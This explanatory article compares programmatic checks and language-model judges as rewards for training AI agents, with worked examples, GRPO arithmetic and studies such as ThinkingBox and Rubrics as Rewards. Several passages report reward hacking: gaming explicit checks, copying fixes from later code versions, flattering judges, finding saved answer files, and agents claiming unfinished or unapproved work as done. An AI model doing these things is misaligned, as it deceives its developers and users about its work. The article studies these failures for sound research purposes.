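# Programmatic checks or language-model judges as the reward for training AI agents

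## How agents are trained by reward, and who or what gives it

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps. It calls tools, runs commands or operates software, reads the result and chooses its next action. Developers train agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, a scorer gives the attempt a number called the *reward*, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The scorer is typically automatic, according to Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and their suppliers for the research group Epoch AI. The scorer may be a program, such as a test that runs the agent's code, or a second language model that marks the attempt against written criteria. Developers disagree about which to rely on, and for which tasks. The choice matters because the training algorithm has no other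 information about which attempts were good.

### One refund, from start to finish

Suppose Ana has two open orders at an online shop, number 501 for a $40 kettle and number 502 for a $25 lamp. She writes to the shop's agent that she no longer wants the kettle and would like the money back on her card.

Before the attempt, the training system sets up the *environment*, the software world in which the agent acts. Here that is a copy of the shop's database, in which both orders have the status "pending" and the table of refunds is empty. The agent has no direct view of this database. It has only a set of tools and whatever the tools return. A good attempt might run like this:

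1. The agent calls `find_orders("Ana")` and gets back the two order numbers.
2. It calls `get_order(501)` and gets the price, the status and the card.
3. It asks Ana to confirm that it should cancel the kettle and refund $40. Ana (in training, usually another language model playing her part) says yes.
4. It calls `cancel_order(501)`, which changes the status of that order to "cancelled".
5. It calls `refund(501, 40, "card")`, which adds a row to the table of refunds.
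6. It tells Ana that $40 is on its way, and the attempt ends.

In the final state, the kettle order is cancelled, the refunds table has one row, and the lamp order is unchanged. The full record of the attempt, including messages and tool calls, is called the *trajectory*, or rollout. A scorer turns the trajectory into a reward, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure. The training algorithm then updates the model, the system restores the database, and the next attempt begins.

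Real training systems follow this pattern closely. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) describes a shared interface for environments, in which `reset()` starts an episode and `step()` submits one action. Each step returns what the agent may observe, a numeric reward and a flag for whether the episode is over. In *Agent World Model* (2026), Wang, Xu and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 such environments, each backed by its own database, and ran 1,024 isolated copies at every training step.

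The closest real example to Ana's refund is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test for customer-service agents. Its retail half has 500 users, 50 products, 1,000 orders and 15 tools, seven of which write to the database. Yao and colleagues built it to measure agents, but the design also works for training them. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) reports training agents on 80 retail tasks from τ-bench's successor, τ²-bench, with a yes-or-no database check as the reward.

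### Two ways to score the attempt

A *programmatic check* is code that decides from the result, or from the state of the environment, whether the task succeeded. The reward it produces goes by the name *verifiable reward*. For the refund, the check could compare the database before and after:

```
passed = (after.order(501).status == "cancelled"
          and after.refunds == [(501, 40, "card")]
          and after.order(502) == before.order(502))
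reward = 1 if passed else 0
```

The kettle order must be cancelled, the refunds table must hold exactly one refund of the right amount to the right place, and the lamp order must be unchanged. It doesn't matter in what sequence the agent looked things up or how it phrased its messages.

Yao and colleagues compare the whole final database with the single correct one. If the customer has asked for information, they also search the agent's messages for it. In a task about returning a water bottle, the messages must contain the strings "54.04" and "41.64", the savings the customer asked about. The comparison is fair only if each task has one correct final database, so they rewrote each customer's instructions until they found no ambiguity left. To find doubtful tasks, they ran every retail task more than 40 times with a model. This is a lot of work per task, and *EnvScaler* (2026) gives it to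 a language model, which breaks each task into a checklist and writes one small function per item to test the final state.

A *judge* is a language model that reads the trajectory and scores it. If the agent works by looking at a screen, the judge is a vision-language model, which can also read screenshots. For the refund, the judge's instructions would include Ana's request, the shop's policy, the transcript of the attempt, and the question "Did the agent cancel and refund the kettle order and leave everything else alone?" A yes becomes a score of 1 and a no becomes 0.

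The judge often works from a *rubric*, a list of written criteria that it marks one by one. The shop's rubric might give five points for cancelling and refunding the right order, three for asking Ana to confirm first, and one for telling her the amount. An agent that skipped the confirmation but did the rest would earn six points of nine, or 0.67, while the check above would give it 1. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, call rubrics a popular way to grade open-ended agent work. In the environments they study, the criteria apply to the files an agent produces and the changes it makes to its environment.

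A database check can read every row exactly, including rows that no tool call ever displayed, so it will catch a refund of $4 in place of $40. It can't detect anything that leaves no trace in the database. If the agent skips the confirmation in step 3, the final state is identical. Yao and colleagues acknowledge a similar case, in which an agent may issue a return without the customer's explicit consent, against policy, and still get full reward. They therefore describe a reward of 1 as possibly necessary for success but not sufficient. The check also misses an agent's promise that Ana will have the money by tonight when the bank takes a week. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, object that experts have to write such checkers by hand for each task, and that the checkers assess badly when a task is open-ended or has several valid solutions.

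A judge has the reverse problem. The transcript shows whether step 3 happened, along with the agent's tone and every promise it made, but it shows the database only through what the tools returned. If a bug makes `refund` return "ok" while attaching the money to order 502, the transcript looks like a success. Cui and colleagues call this *partial state observability*. A recording of the attempt shows only what appeared on screen, while the decisive evidence may be in files, settings or background processes. They add that the one step that matters is easy to miss in a recording of dozens of steps.

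Developers can reduce both limits. Yao and colleagues' string search gives a program some access to the conversation. Cui and colleagues give their judge tools, so it can check the shop's order page when an agent claims to have bought a book. Wang and colleagues run a database comparison first and give the judge the output along with the trajectory. Even with these changes, the two kinds of scorer still differ, because code always gives the same verdict for the same state, while a judge's verdict depends on how a model interprets the evidence.

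### How a reward changes the agent

An agent can learn little from a reward of 1 if it nearly always gets Ana's refund right, and much more if it nearly always fails. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind much of the work on training agents, therefore compares each reward with an expected reward, which it calculates by having the model attempt the same task several times and averaging the results. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced GRPO. The older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), instead trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate the expected reward.

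Each attempt then gets an *advantage*:

$$A = \frac{r - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

where $r$ is the attempt's own reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group.

Let the agent try the refund eight times and succeed once. The mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125. The success lies 0.875 above it and each failure 0.125 below. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance:

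$$\sqrt{\frac{0.875^2 + 7 \times 0.125^2}{8}} \approx 0.331$$

So the success gets 0.875 / 0.331, about +2.65, and each failure gets −0.125 / 0.331, about −0.38. Other results for the same group size follow in the same way:

| Successes in eight | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none occurred | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
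| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none occurred |

(These figures divide by the group size inside the square root, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes it out. Dividing by seven, the other common convention, gives +2.47 and −0.35 for the case of one success.)

In a group of 0/1 rewards with a share $p$ of successes, a success gets $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and a failure gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, so the rarer outcome gets the larger absolute value. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias of the method, because the standard deviation shrinks when nearly all attempts get the same reward, and dividing by it gives extra weight to tasks that the model almost always passes or almost always fails.

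When all eight attempts get the same reward, every reward equals the mean and the top of the fraction is zero. The bottom is zero too, so implementations add a tiny constant there, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) notes. The advantage is then 0, and the model learns nothing from the group. People who build tasks therefore have to consider pass rates. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts, before they would train on a task, and one suggested retiring a task once its pass rate reached about 70%.

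The update raises or lowers the probability of the actions in each attempt in proportion to the advantage. To keep any one step from changing the model too much, training caps how much a changed probability can count and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. In the version that Wang and colleagues use for agents, every action in a trajectory gets the same advantage. If the successful refund included an unnecessary third look-up of the lamp order, that look-up also gets +2.65. Training can remove the unnecessary step only through comparison over many groups, in which some successes lack it.

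### When the verdict is wrong

The formula uses $r$ whether or not it is correct. A *false positive* is a failed attempt that the scorer rewards. If it is the only attempt in its group of eight with a reward of 1, it gets +2.65. A *false negative* is a successful attempt that the scorer does not reward.

Wang and colleagues give an example of each kind of error to illustrate why they combine a check with a judge, so the examples show that such errors happen but not how often. In one, a tool error led an agent to create a duplicate of an existing event and then add a session to the duplicate. All its later calls succeeded, and a judge that saw only the transcript could have marked the task complete. The database comparison showed that the original event had not changed. In the other, an agent had to create a routine, but a fault in the environment left the database looking the same before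 and after. A strict check that expected a difference would have recorded a failure, though the trajectory showed that the agent had done what the task asked.

Some rewards are wrong because of a technical failure rather than a scorer's misjudgement. Sergio Paniego, an OpenEnv maintainer, found that in a project to train a model to paint watercolours with code, a rendering timeout or an unavailable scorer produced a reward of zero, the same as a bad painting. Paniego changed the system to return no reward then and left the affected attempts out of the group.

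*Reward hacking* is earning a high reward without doing what the task's author wanted. A single false positive may be luck, but training strengthens whatever earns reward, so a trick that works once tends to become a habit. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says reward hacking arises whenever training optimises an imperfect stand-in for the real goal, and that it looks different under each scorer. When a program gives the reward, the model games the explicit rule. If the shop's check had left out its last line, an agent that cancelled all of Ana's orders and refunded only the kettle would pass. Barber and Denain heard of a real example in coding, where a model asked to fix a bug looks up later versions of the same project, in which someone has already fixed it. When a judge gives the reward, the model exploits it through wording,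 using flattery, self-praise and length. A refund agent might learn to end every conversation by confidently listing everything it has put right, whether or not it has.

### From human preferences to verifiable rewards

Learned scorers predate today's AI agents. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people compared pairs of short segments of behaviour, a neural network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, applied the method to language models. Labellers compared outputs, a *reward model* learned to predict their preferences, and PPO trained the language model to score well with it. People preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Today's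 language-model judges developed from reward models, but they apply standards set out in written instructions and need no training on comparisons.

In November 2024 Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, replaced the reward model with a function that gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They trained on about 30,000 prompts, which were either school and competition mathematics problems, where the function compared the final answer with a known one, or instructions with constraints that code could test. They called this Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards. Lambert, in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, recalls that they had planned to call it "RL with Ground Truth rewards". "Verifiable" covers more, since tests can confirm a piece of code even when many different programs would be correct. Lambert also points out that researchers had already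 trained language models on the correctness of their answers in 2022 and 2023, at smaller scale or with some loss of the models' other abilities.

According to Lambert, OpenAI's o1 in September 2024 and then *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made the method the industry's priority. The DeepSeek team first trained a model called R1-Zero using only rule-based rewards, which checked whether the final answer matched the known one, whether the program passed its test cases, and whether the output followed the required format. R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The team did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them prone to reward hacking. It still used them to train the finished R1 on general requests, where no rule could determine whether an answer was helpful.

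All of this concerned single answers. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) formally describes earlier training on human preferences as a one-step decision problem, in which the model receives a prompt, gives a response and gets a score. An agent takes many steps, changes its environment as it acts, and sees only part of that environment, so its reward may come at the end, along the way for progress, or both. Scoring an agent is also harder than checking a sum, which only requires comparing two numbers. To check Ana's refund, the scorer has to examine everything in the environment that should have changed and everything that should not have.

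Barber and Denain found that training tasks began with mathematics and coding, and that much of the growth is now in office work, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent's reward still typically comes from a program that returns 1 or 0 after the attempt. When it isn't clear how to write such a program, the guide lists a judge, a rubric, or people who score a random sample so that developers can calibrate an automatic scorer against their scores.

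Developers draw four conclusions from this. Some would keep training to tasks where a program can decide success, and accept that this leaves work out. Others would have a judge score the attempts, so that they can train on any task someone can describe. A third group also prefers programs but wants to generate many more tasks that suit them, as *EnvScaler* does. A fourth combines the two, as in *AgentOmnia* (2026), where a router sends each trajectory to rules, a rubric or both, and a judge takes over when a rule fails to run. These groups disagree mostly about facts, including how much useful work leaves a result that code can test, how often each kind of scorer errs and in which direction, and what an agent learns from those errors. They also disagree about whether agents can game a program or a judge more easily, and which method produces the better agent when a developer trains the same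 agent both ways. Another dispute is over partial success, such as whether an agent that cancels Ana's order but forgets the refund should earn half the reward or none.

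## The case for training only on what a program can check

Developers who want to train only on programmatic checks argue that a language-model judge scores the agent's account of its work, so the agent can learn to improve the account without improving the work. Kundu (2026), in *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed*, describes ThinkingBox, Microsoft's environment for testing and training agents on office tasks, as grading agents "on the records they leave behind, not the sentences they generate". They also argue that a program gives the same result the same reward every time, costs little to run, and applies the same standard throughout training, and that engineers can read and repair it.

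DeepSeek took this position for R1's reasoning tasks in January 2025, though it kept reward models for general requests. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic Thinking*, the team warned that a learned scorer "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale training. A long training run gives the model a huge number of attempts, so it is likely to find any scoring error that raises its reward.

### The main kinds of check

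For a bug fix, the usual check is a set of hidden tests. Suppose a calendar program wrongly treats 2100 as a leap year. The task's author writes tests that check the number of days in February 2100, and runs them on the broken program, where they must fail, and on a known repair, where they must pass. The agent gets the broken program and the bug report but never sees the tests. When the agent finishes, the system runs the hidden tests on its version, along with the project's older tests in case the repair broke something else. The reward is 1 only if every test passes.

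In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a survey of more than 50 papers, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) describe running the code as the most faithful reward for software tasks. They also note that testing a whole project takes a lot of compute, so some teams use substitutes that need less, such as how closely the agent's fix resembles a known one.

For office tasks, the check can compare the final database with a target. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a traveller who wants a quiet hotel room:

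1. The system loads the starting records. The booking's list of special requests is empty and the support ticket is open.
2. The agent talks to a simulated traveller, who gives the booking reference and the preference only if the agent asks, and it changes records through its tools.
3. The system collects the final records and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any record changes.
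4. It compares this with the hash of the target database, where the booking contains the request and the ticket is solved with the right resolution.

An agent that tells the traveller "I've added your request" without adding it fails at step 4. As with Ana's refund, the order of the tool calls doesn't matter, so the agent can skip an unnecessary look-up or retry after a temporary error. Microsoft still uses a judge to check one thing, whether the agent told the traveller that the hotel can't guarantee the room, because the database has no field for that.

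When the agent works with files or applications, a script can inspect their final state. *Customizing multiturn AI agents with reinforcement learning* describes an agent that found no `rename_file` function and used `move_file` instead. The agent gets its reward only after the last turn, and a script that checks for the right file in the right place would accept either route. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Yang, He-Yueya and Liang, 2026) covers agents that build machine-learning models, and gives the finished model's performance on held-out data as an example of a verifier. This verifier produces a number instead of the yes or no that the other checks give.

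Exact match suits searches that end in one short answer. The program puts the agent's answer and the stored answer into the same format, for instance by lowercasing them and removing punctuation, and compares them. Finding the answer may be much harder than checking it. Wei (2025) cites BrowseComp, a set of search problems that often require browsing hundreds of websites, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. However, the program will reject a correct answer written in a form the programmer didn't anticipate, such as "two thousand" when the stored answer is "2,000". If an answer has several parts, the program can count matches. In *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* (2026), an agent extracts the date, province, event type and number of people detained from a press release, and its grade is the number of fields that match a reference answer.

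### What makes a program a good trainer

Masud and colleagues describe rewards from tests and similar tools as deterministic and independent of any model, whereas learned evaluators may drift as models change. A developer can freeze a judge to stop the drift. But training keeps changing the agent's attempts, so the frozen judge ends up scoring work unlike anything its developers tested it on. A program doesn't have this problem if its rule is right. (If the rule has a hole, the hole stays there too.)

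Repeatable verdicts also need a repeatable environment. In ThinkingBox, every attempt starts from a fresh copy of the records, because changes left by one attempt could affect the reward for the next. The ThinkingBox adapter for OpenEnv also reports infrastructure failures separately from failed attempts.

Cost is a weaker argument for programmatic checks when tasks are long. In a report on systems that automatically improve prompts, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) puts simple mechanical checks at practically nothing and one judge call at around 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). But one run of the 100-case evaluation suite took about 45 million tokens. When the attempts themselves use that many, replacing a judge with a program saves only a small share of the total tokens.

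Work on database queries shows that a faulty check can be repaired. An agent gets a question in English and writes a database query in SQL, and the plain check compares the query's result with that of a reference query. *Putting Task Expertise into RL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) identifies two flaws in this check. Two queries can return the same rows without meaning the same thing. For example, a query that doesn't exclude cancelled orders looks correct on a database that has none. The result also doesn't show whether the agent used the background knowledge that came with the question. Zhu and colleagues had experts verify the training set, reshaped the reward, and trained a model that exceeded human accuracy on the BIRD benchmark, which is 92.96%. Frontier models score in the mid-80s. The original check was faulty, but people could find the faults by reading the data and the code.

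### ThinkingBox: a database check as the reward

Microsoft built ThinkingBox to measure agents and then used its verdicts to train one. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, define the verdict as a product:

$$V = c_1 \times c_2 \times \dots \times c_m$$

Each $c$ is one check, worth 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, so a single failure makes the reward 0. The benchmark has 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. In 30 of them, a judge also answers yes-or-no questions about the agent's final message.

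The team trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, for 50 steps of GRPO on tasks outside the benchmark. PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of the release, says there were 187 of these. The team had run the untrained model on candidate tasks and kept those with a mixture of successes and failures, since GRPO learns nothing from a group with identical rewards. Each model then attempted every benchmark task 20 times:

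| Result on 507 tasks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average success per attempt | 51.7% | 60.8% |
| Tasks solved in all 20 attempts | 38 | 107 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 453 | 446 |

The model became much more consistent at tasks it could already do sometimes, but it didn't gain new ones overall. The team's explanation is that training concentrated the model's behaviour on approaches that work repeatedly and dropped some rarer ones. Claude Opus 5.5 is still far more consistent, solving 241 tasks in all 20 attempts.

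Microsoft's own post, *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026), gives a good example of what the model learned. A traveller wants to change a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a deluxe room, and company policy requires a manager's approval first. Before training, the model made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts, refunded money, closed the ticket and told the traveller it was done. After training, it left the booking and payments alone in all 20 attempts. According to PyTorchKR, 19 of those attempts also got every other record right.

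A weaker model gained less on tasks it had rarely completed before training. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B by adjusting only a small set of added parameters. Its success rate rose from 19.9% to 41.9% in retail, but only from 1.2% to 2.4% on the bank's tasks.

These results show that a database check is enough to train a better office agent, but not that it works better than a judge, because Microsoft did not train a matching model on a judge's scores.

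### When a judge has the last word

Wahi supplies evidence about what a judge might have done. For several months, Wahi ran loops for contract analysis, legal compliance and code quality in which one language model rewrote another's instructions and the system kept whichever version scored best. The loops changed prompts, not model weights, so they were not reinforcement learning, but the analogy is close because both processes search for whatever earns a high score.

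Wahi lists eleven failures in four classes:

| Class | One example |
|---|---|
| Judge bias | A code library contained live passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 and called the error handling defensive. |
| Faults in the scoring software | A rewrite deleted the judge's rubric, and the judge's output became unreadable. The software filled in a 3 for every score, which happened to be closer to the human average, so the system adopted the broken prompt. |
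| Wrong answer keys | A bug labelled a contract without its mandatory tax clauses as compliant. To agree with the label, the optimizer deleted the correct tax rules from the agent's instructions. |
| Reward hacking | Agents found saved answer files and scored 47 out of 47. Without access to the files, the score was 68.1%. |

Only some of these failures count against judges. A purely programmatic reward can also have buggy scoring code, a wrong answer key or an answer file in the wrong folder. One of the failures Wahi reports comes from a program that compared quoted contract text word by word and rejected correct quotations for leaving out boilerplate. But the reward hacking class includes a clear failure of a judge. An optimizer learned to fill the agent's explanations with terms the judge rewarded, and the pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0% although the agent got no better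 at finding defects.

Wahi reports results for a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. After tuning, it gave exactly the reference score for 80% of the 15 code directories used for tuning, but for only 51.9% of the full set of 54. People had scored only those 15 directories. A second model, itself tuned to the human scores, had labelled the other 39. The percentages correspond to 12 of 15 and 28 of 54, so the judge matched 16 of the 39 model-labelled directories, or 41%. The drop could come from the judge overfitting to its 15 examples, from errors in the second model's labels, or from both, so it is weaker evidence about agreement with people than it first appears.

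Wahi's four rounds of changes to the judge's instructions, including stricter definitions and caps on the score for known defects, did not improve exact agreement. Making the judge write its reasons before its score raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. An engineer who finds a condition missing from a database check can add it and know that the program will apply it, but can't be sure that a judge will apply a sentence added to its rubric.

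Wahi concludes that a mechanical rejection should always override a judge's approval, and never the reverse. Wahi does not rule out judges, however, and calls them "the only scalable option for semantic evaluation".

### Wei's argument, and the work left out

Jason Wei, an AI researcher, makes a broader argument for training on verifiable tasks. Many tasks, such as sudoku puzzles, are much easier to check than to do. Wei's "verifier's law" is that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He considers a task verifiable if people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely matches the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked.

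Wei's evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But Wei also says that benchmarks without most of the properties that make a task easy to verify would struggle to become popular, so there are few hard-to-verify benchmarks to compare against. The law doesn't settle whether a program or a language model should do the scoring. A language-model judge is also fast and can run many times in parallel, so the two sides disagree over whether its verdicts track quality closely enough.

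The obvious objection is that much work has no target database or answer key. Microsoft's own *Continuous improvement of agents and the evolution of evaluations* (2026) argues that reference answers "can only capture limited agent outputs" and recommends rubrics that experts in the field refine. One reply is that skills learned on checkable tasks will carry over to the rest, but ThinkingBox offers little support for this. Microsoft's announcement presented the benchmark as a test on unfamiliar domains, but PyTorchKR found that the code's documentation described the tasks as new tasks from the same domains and disclaimed any broader result.

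A better reply is that people can make a task checkable by doing some of the work in advance. Wei gives the examples of an answer key for a mathematics problem and a good set of tests for a coding problem. ThinkingBox did the same for hotel bookings and insurance claims, which at first sight seem to need a judge. Its authors fixed the starting records, the company's policies and what the customer knows, and after that a program could decide most of the tasks. They did this once per task, and every later attempt benefits. (Some developers now have language models do this preparation.)

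Wei acknowledges that preparation has limits. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Supporters of training only on what a program can check would leave such tasks out, because they think an unreliable reward can do more harm than none. Wahi's compliance agent had been catching the missing tax clauses until a bad label led the optimizer to remove the agent's rules for catching them.

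## The case for letting a language model judge the agent's work

Training only on what a program can check leaves out much of the work people want agents to do. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026), a company's report on training a model for office work, gives the examples of litigation chronologies and diligence memos, which assess a business before someone buys it. No test suite can pass or fail these documents, because their quality often depends on judgment and taste. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that 56.4% of all real language-model use, not only use of agents, is open-ended, such as creative writing, advice and explanation. Developers who train on a judge's scores think an imperfect reward for this work is better than none.

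They also argue that a check tests only what its author thought to include. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) points out that a yes-or-no reward for the final answer carries no information about the reasoning behind it, so an agent that values a company correctly because two errors cancel out gets full reward. A judge that reads the agent's steps might catch both errors. Writing a custom script for every task also costs too much for large-scale training, according to *CUARewardBench* (2025), a test of judges for agents that operate software.

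### Judging can be easier than doing

People can often recognise a good story without being able to write one. Motwani and colleagues define the same gap for a language model. Let $Q(x, y)$ be the quality, from 0 to 1, of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The model's ability to write is the average quality of a single response, and its ability to judge is the average quality of the response it picks as the best of $N$ of its own:

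$$G = \mathbb{E}[Q(x, y)] \qquad V_N = \mathbb{E}[Q(x, y_{\text{picked}})]$$

The gap exists if $V_N$ is greater than $G$ for some $N$. A model that picked at random would have $V_N = G$.

In one experiment, two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, each wrote several stories per prompt, compared every pair and picked the story with the most wins. GPT-5.2, used as a proxy for true quality, preferred the picked stories to stories generated in a single attempt more than half the time, even when the model had only two to choose from. The preference grew with the number of stories and was stronger for the 8B model at every number tested. The difference between the models fits another argument for judges, that they improve as models do, but two small models are weak evidence for a trend.

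GPT-5.2 is itself a judge, so this result shows only that a small model's preferences agree with a larger model's. Motwani and colleagues got better evidence by training Qwen3-4B with a frozen copy of the original model as the judge. In human evaluations, the trained model won 70.5% of comparisons with the original. The judge's preferences were therefore good enough to train a model that wrote better stories than the judge could.

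Paper Instruments expresses less confidence that stronger models will solve the problem of grading. It argues that reliable grading depends on how precisely each criterion separates good answers from bad ones, not on "simply choosing a stronger or agentic judge".

### From a verdict to a number

The simplest judged reward is a single score. The judge reads the attempt and rates it from 1 to 10, and the training system rescales the rating to between 0 and 1. This works for any task that someone can describe, but the judge has to choose its own criteria and may give similar attempts a 6 in one call and an 8 in another.

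A rubric replaces the overall impression with smaller questions:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if the attempt meets criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_i$ is the criterion's weight. Suppose a city council asks an agent for a report on replacing its diesel buses with electric ones. The weights below are those that *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave to essential, important and optional criteria and to "pitfalls", which are common mistakes that a good answer avoids.

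| Criterion | Weight | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the lifetime cost of both kinds of bus | 1.0 (essential) | 1 | 1 |
| Gives a source for every cost figure | 0.7 (important) | 0 | 1 |
| Describes a similar city's experience | 0.3 (optional) | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids presenting the maker's advertised range as a measured one | 0.9 (pitfall) | 1 | 0 |

The weights add up to 2.9. Report A earns 2.2 / 2.9, or 0.76, and Report B earns 2.0 / 2.9, or 0.69. If the council cared more about sources than about the advertised range, swapping those two weights would make B win by the same margin. Gunjal and colleagues point out that a programmatic check is the special case of this formula with one criterion that code can decide. They also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall score, so nobody had to choose numerical weights.

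A judge's scale can vary when it scores attempts in separate calls, and ranking the attempts against each other deals with this. OpenPipe's *RULER*, a ready-made reward function, shows the judge all the attempts at a task together and has it score each from 0 to 1. According to OpenPipe, comparing attempts is easier for language models than scoring them in isolation. GRPO also uses only the differences between scores within a group, so if the judge scores every attempt 0.2 too high, the mean rises by 0.2 as well and the error does no harm.

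OpenPipe goes further and says that only the ranking matters, which is not quite right. Scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 produce advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22, while 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 produce +0.84, +0.56 and −1.40, although the order is the same. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. If seven attempts score 0.10 and one scores 0.12, that one gets +2.65, exactly what a lone success in a group of eight gets from a yes-or-no check. This can help an agent learn from eight failures, one of which came closer than the rest. It can also reinforce a random wobble in the judge's scores. (Motwani and colleagues use a version of GRPO that leaves the division out.)

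OpenPipe recommends four to eight attempts per group because very large groups can make the judge less reliable. In its launch tests, models trained with RULER slightly outperformed models trained with hand-written rewards on three of the four tasks.

A vision-language model can judge agents that operate a screen. In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) give the model the user's instruction and the final screenshot, and use its verdict on whether the agent completed the task as the reward. But if the agent saved a file and closed the window, the final screenshot may show only an empty desktop. The judge in *SEAgent* (2025) therefore examines the screenshots from the whole attempt, step by step. *OSReward* (2026) reports that vision judges err mainly by accepting incomplete tasks, and that small models trained as judges can match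 commercial models at a fraction of the cost.

The forms differ a good deal in cost. For eight attempts at one task, with a four-criterion rubric where the form needs one, the judge's work is roughly this:

| Form of reward | Preparation for each task | Judge calls |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | None | 8 |
| Rubric, one call per criterion | Four criteria | 32 |
| Rubric, one overall score | Four criteria | 8 |
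| All attempts ranked together | None | 1 long call |
| Every pair compared on every criterion | Four criteria | 112 |
| Final screenshot | None | 8, with one image each |
| All screenshots | None | 8, often with dozens of images each |

### What a rubric adds to a plain score

Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, tested whether the extra preparation is worthwhile. They collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions with reference answers, and had GPT-4o and o3-mini write a rubric for each question, with 7.5 criteria on average. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using 16 answers per question and gpt-4o-mini as the judge.

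Compared with training on a plain 1-to-10 score, the best rubric method produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The HealthBench gain is harder to interpret because gpt-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the final answers. GPQA-Diamond has an answer key, so its smaller gain is stronger evidence that the model learned something besides how to score well with its judge.

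A second experiment trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others, which separates the effect of the rubric from the effect of the reference answer:

| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference | 35.9% |
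| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

A reference answer or a rubric alone added about eight points, and the two together added twelve. Model-written rubrics did about as well as human ones, as long as the model could see a good answer. Removing the importance labels changed little (38.8%, against 37.2% for the full rubric), so the content of the criteria may matter more than their exact weights. Rubrics also made small judges more useful. A 7-billion-parameter judge gave the worst training results when it scored without a rubric, but nearly matched larger judges when it had one.

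Automatically written rubrics have their own failures. One of the published science questions asks how "immulcifiers" affect solubility, apparently a garbling of "emulsifiers". The model that wrote the rubric repeated the error and gave a weight of 4 to explaining what immulcifiers do. An answer that pointed out the mistake could lose those points.

### Memos, forecasts and other office work

Gunjal and colleagues trained models on single answers and left agents to future research. Paper Instruments applied rubrics to agents in October 2026. It trained GLM-5.3 Flash, an open model, on generated tasks in finance, law, consulting and operations. Each task consists of an environment, an instruction and a rubric, and each field has its own pipeline for generating tasks.

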